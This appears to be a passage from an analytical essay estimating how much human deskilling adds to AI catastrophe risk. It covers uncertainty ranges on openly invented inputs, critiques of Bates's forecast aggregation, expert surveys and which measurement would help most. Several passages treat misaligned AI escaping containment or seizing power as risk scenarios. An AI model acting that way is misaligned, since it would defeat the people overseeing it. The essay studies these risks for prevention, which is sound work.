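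The original writer still has a point about the labels. The table of four worlds treats misalignment, usually called a risk, the same way as deskilling, usually called a risk factor. According to the reply, what counts as a factor depends on what someone is working on. Someone in biosecurity may treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone working to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan may treat bioterrorism as one. Similarly, an alignment researcher could regard deskilling as background, and an education ministry could regard misalignment that way. If both published estimates based on the invented example, each would include the same 1.0 points, and anyone adding the two estimates would have to subtract those points once.

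## How uncertain the estimates are and what they can be used for

The running example gives deskilling's contribution as a single figure, an invented 1.2 percentage points. With real data, every input would be a range, and the result would be a wider one. For the chain from AI failure to lasting harm,

contribution = s × u₀ × r₀ × (k − 1).

Here s is the chance of a serious AI failure, u₀ is the chance that practised people don't catch it, r₀ is the chance that they then don't repair the harm, and k is the factor by which deskilling multiplies the risk. The excess multiplier, k − 1, equals 1 when deskilling doubles the risk. The invented numbers give 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 1, or 1.2%.

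Suppose an estimator is 90% sure that each of the four inputs lies between a third of its stated value and three times that value. If all four were three times too low, the true contribution would be 81 times the estimate. Independent errors rarely all go in the same direction, though, and some cancel out. If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the 90% range for a product of n such inputs is a factor of 3^√n either way. With four inputs the factor is 9, so the invented estimate of 1.2 points becomes a range from about 0.13 to 10.8 points.

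This range depends heavily on the errors being independent. If AI turned out to be faster and more capable than expected, serious failures might be more common, harder to catch and harder to repair. In the extreme case where the four errors always move together, the factor is 81 and the range is 0.015 to 97 points (again with invented numbers).

### Limits on the inputs

The top of the first range, 10.8 points, is more than the invented 10% total it is supposed to be part of. An estimator could let the total rise too, since the 10% is itself uncertain, but one who trusts the 10% has to discard every combination of inputs that gives a higher figure.

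Whatever the total is, a lognormal range for the invented probability of 0.3 has no upper limit, so it includes impossible values above 1. Putting the range on the odds instead fixes this, as it did for multipliers.

A high baseline probability also limits how large the multiplier can be, so the inputs can't be fully independent. These limits lower the top of the range but barely change the bottom.

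### Why the mean is more than twice the median

The invented 1.2 points is the median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is higher, because tripling a number adds more than dividing it by three takes away. If the contribution were equally likely to be three times higher or three times lower, the two possibilities would be 3.6 and 0.4 points, which average 2.0. For a lognormal distribution,

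mean = median × exp(σ² / 2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A 90% range of a factor of 9 either way makes σ about 1.34, so the mean is about 2.4 times the median, or 2.9 points. Limits on the inputs would bring it down. (These numbers are invented as well.)

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) applied this kind of analysis to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. Bates then assembled 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 1.6%, and about half of the forecasts were below 3%. A single low answer makes the whole product low, because multiplying it by the other probabilities can't raise it.

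Bates's conclusion that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think doesn't follow. When the draws for each step are independent, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so it stays near 18.7%. In about 5% of the artificial forecasts, the risk is 50% or more, which keeps the mean high. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should put the probability of a catastrophe at 5.05%, not at the geometric mean of 1%.

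The median and the geometric mean are still useful because they show that the risk is probably well below the mean. Anyone estimating the risk from deskilling should report both the median and the mean. The mean is the right figure for calculating total AI risk, but it is less reliable than the median because it depends on extreme cases that nobody has data on.

Bates also warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. For example, a respondent who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think it will be easy to contain, and randomly mixing answers from different people removes that correlation.

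### Even the direction is uncertain

A lognormal range for the excess multiplier can never fall below zero, so using one assumes that deskilling raises the risk. The alternative is to put the range on the multiplier itself, for example from a third of the invented value of 2 to three times that value (0.67 to 6). With the other inputs fixed at their invented values, deskilling then contributes between minus 0.4 and 6 points, with a 15% chance that it lowers total AI risk.

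Only evidence about the multiplier can show whether deskilling raises or lowers the risk, because the other three inputs are all positive and affect only the size of the contribution. The evidence so far mostly suggests that deskilling raises the risk. In the eardrum and mammogram experiments, experienced doctors resisted wrong AI suggestions better than beginners did. A 15% chance of a negative effect therefore looks high for catching failures, but there is almost no evidence about recovery.

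### What surveys have asked experts

No survey or study seems to have directly estimated how much deskilling adds to total AI risk. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI and, according to the study's supplement, "becoming cognitively enfeebled". Another was overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it.

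The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic measures against it. This is not an estimate of how much enfeeblement adds to existential risk, because the study counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe, which is far less than an existential one. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI by 2030. The enfeeblement category also combines lost skill with lost control, and experts rated its total harm rather than how much of that harm keeping skills would prevent.

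The written comments are more relevant to deskilling. One expert in the supplement put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% with business as usual and 5% with pragmatic measures, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in. Another worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not simply turn them off. This is the kind of recovery failure included in the chain, but the expert gave no probability for it.

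Experts also seem unsure how much weight overreliance deserves. It ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to name their top three concerns, but only twentieth in severity. The two rankings come from different groups, since experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. People outside the field may overrate overreliance, or the severity scale may not capture what worries them about it.

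An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers to divide the probability among five catastrophe scenarios and an "other" category, and 75 replied. This format can't measure a risk factor well. A respondent who believes that a misaligned system will succeed because nobody has the skill to stop it has to put that future under one heading, even though removing either cause would have prevented it.

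The most promising survey format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A survey on deskilling could ask for the same probability under two scenarios, one in which people lose their skills and one in which they keep them.

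Forecasters asked only "How likely is a catastrophe if people keep their skills?" might picture a world with little AI use. In an earlier invented example, that confusion turned 1.2 points into an apparent 4.8. The question should therefore ask them to imagine that something kept skills up while AI use stayed as they expect. It would also be better to calculate the difference in risk for each forecaster before taking a median, because people who disagree about total AI risk may agree about how much skill changes it. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk.

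### When the choice of model outweighs the data

The ranges so far come from varying the inputs to the chain while assuming the chain itself is correct. The uncertainty can be much larger when the model itself is in question, as a dispute about war shows. Stephen Clare, whose scenario model attributed nearly all the risk from great-power war to new weapons, had also estimated about a 1% chance per century that a war would cause human extinction. He based that estimate on historical data on war deaths, assuming they follow a power law, in which enormous wars are rare but their probability is never negligible.

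A critic fitted 111 types of curve to similar data. The power law gave a 0.0122% chance per year of a war that kills everyone, almost exactly what Clare's estimate implies. But many other curves also fitted the data well, and most of them gave a chance of practically zero. The median of the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion, which is roughly two billion times lower than Clare's figure.

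The method of combining the curves mattered just as much. The mean of the same 100 curves was 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median and ten times Clare's figure. Another participant argued for something close to the mean, because if each curve might be the true one, the chance of extinction is the average of the chances they give. The critic accepted this in theory but preferred the median in practice, since one badly chosen curve can dominate a mean.

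The mean seems right in principle, but only if the weights reflect how plausible each model is. Nobody has reason to think that every type of curve in a software library is equally likely to describe war. With equal weights, the answer depends on which curves the programmers happened to include.

Clare agreed that the original estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but thought one in 16 trillion a year was far too low for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. Clare also doubted that old wars are a good guide to new ones, because weapons have become much more destructive. Someone else made the same argument about AI, saying that deaths from traffic and factory accidents can't show that machines are unable to wipe out humanity, because cars are a poor guide to advanced AI. Records of past automation failures are similarly weak evidence about deskilling, because they describe systems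 that people could switch off and failures that ended.

Deskilling has its own competing models. In one, every bit of lost skill makes failures slightly harder to stop. In another, nothing happens until too few skilled people remain to run a power grid. In a third, AI monitors do nearly all the checking and lost human skill hardly matters. Suppose an estimator gives equal weight to the chain, with its invented 1.2 points, and to a monitor model that implies a contribution 100,000 times smaller. The mean is 0.6 points and the geometric mean is about 0.004. No study of doctors or programmers would narrow that gap, because the disagreement is about what AI monitors can do. (These numbers are invented too.)

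### Do such numbers mislead?

One objection to giving a number is that readers may mistake a guess for a measurement, especially if it has a decimal place. Someone may quote "1.2 percentage points" without mentioning that the inputs were invented. People who forecast existential catastrophe also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get every day, because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it.

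Published estimates vary widely, which supports this objection. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

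Averaging many guesses helps only if their errors differ, and surveys may recruit people who share a view. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the question's framing.

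Some critics would make society more resilient without estimating the probabilities. A government doesn't need to know the chance of an AI failure to see that somebody should be able to restart the power grid by hand. This is a good argument for cheap precautions that help in many kinds of disaster. It is less helpful when precautions are expensive or compete with one another, such as when a government must choose between paying engineers to stay in practice and funding research on AI monitors.

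The reply to the critics is that people who refuse to give a number still make decisions that assume one. A ministry that spends nothing on maintaining people's skills is treating deskilling's contribution to the risk as negligible, and nobody can examine its reasons. When the estimate is a product of stated inputs, a reader can object to a particular input. Someone who thinks practised people would miss 60% of serious AI failures, rather than the invented 30%, can change that figure and see how the estimate changes.

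Rankings can also be right when the total is badly wrong. In the four-case model's invented figures, deskilling adds 1.0 points through stoppable misaligned AI and 0.2 through ordinary failures. If each figure could be nine times higher or lower, with independent errors, the first would still be larger about four times in five. Errors that affect both figures equally, such as a wrong guess about how fast skills fade, wouldn't change the order.

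Even a wide range may be enough for a decision. Suppose a government would pay for regular emergency drills if deskilling added at least 0.1 points. The whole invented range, from 0.13 to 10.8, is above that, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the multiplier might be below 1, the case for drills is weaker, and the government would have reason to find out whether it is before paying for them.

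On balance, the numbers are worth producing if anyone who quotes them also gives the ranges and describes the numbers as "invented". They are a poor basis for comparing deskilling with a risk estimated by another method, because the change of method could easily affect the result more than any real difference between the risks.

### Which measurement would help most

If all four inputs are equally uncertain, each accounts for a quarter of the uncertainty in the result, and no input is more worth measuring than the others. In practice, some are much better known than others, so the table gives each input its own range. All the numbers are invented, but inputs with weaker evidence or more disagreement have wider ranges. The last column shows each input's share of the spread in the logarithm of the contribution.

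| Input | Stated value (invented) | 90% range (invented) | Contribution if only this input varies (invented) | Share of the uncertainty (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess multiplier from deskilling | 1 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.24 to 6.0 points | 42% |
| Chance of a serious AI failure | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 points | 31% |
| Chance that practised people don't repair the harm | 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 3.6 points | 19% |
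| Chance that practised people don't catch the failure | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.4 points | 8% |

With all four inputs uncertain, the contribution could be about 12 times higher or lower than 1.2 points. Learning the exact excess multiplier would reduce that factor to about 7. Learning exactly how often practised people miss a failure would only reduce it to about 11, although studies of skill come closest to measuring this input. (These factors follow from the invented ranges.)

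The excess multiplier also comes first because it is the only input that could change the sign of the estimate, and because researchers can partly measure it by giving practised and unpractised teams the same failures to handle. The chance of a serious AI failure comes second in the table, but no experiment can measure it directly. Estimators will have to rely on forecasts, which are also essential for estimating the rest of total AI risk.

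Bates found something similar by comparing the artificial forecasts that came out safe with the dangerous ones. The most informative question, apart from whether someone deliberately tells an AI system to do something catastrophic, was whether people could contain a system that was seizing power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents. That difference explained nearly all the gap between the two groups' totals. Containment is also the step in Carlsmith's argument where human skill matters most directly, so research on it would inform estimates of both misalignment and deskilling.

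The multiplier combines two effects, poorer catching and poorer recovery. Poorer recovery deserves to be studied first because no study has measured it and it adds more risk than poorer catching in the running example, although the example's numbers are invented. A power company could start by switching off its control software in a simulator and timing two crews as they restore the grid, one that has practised by hand in the past year and one that has not.
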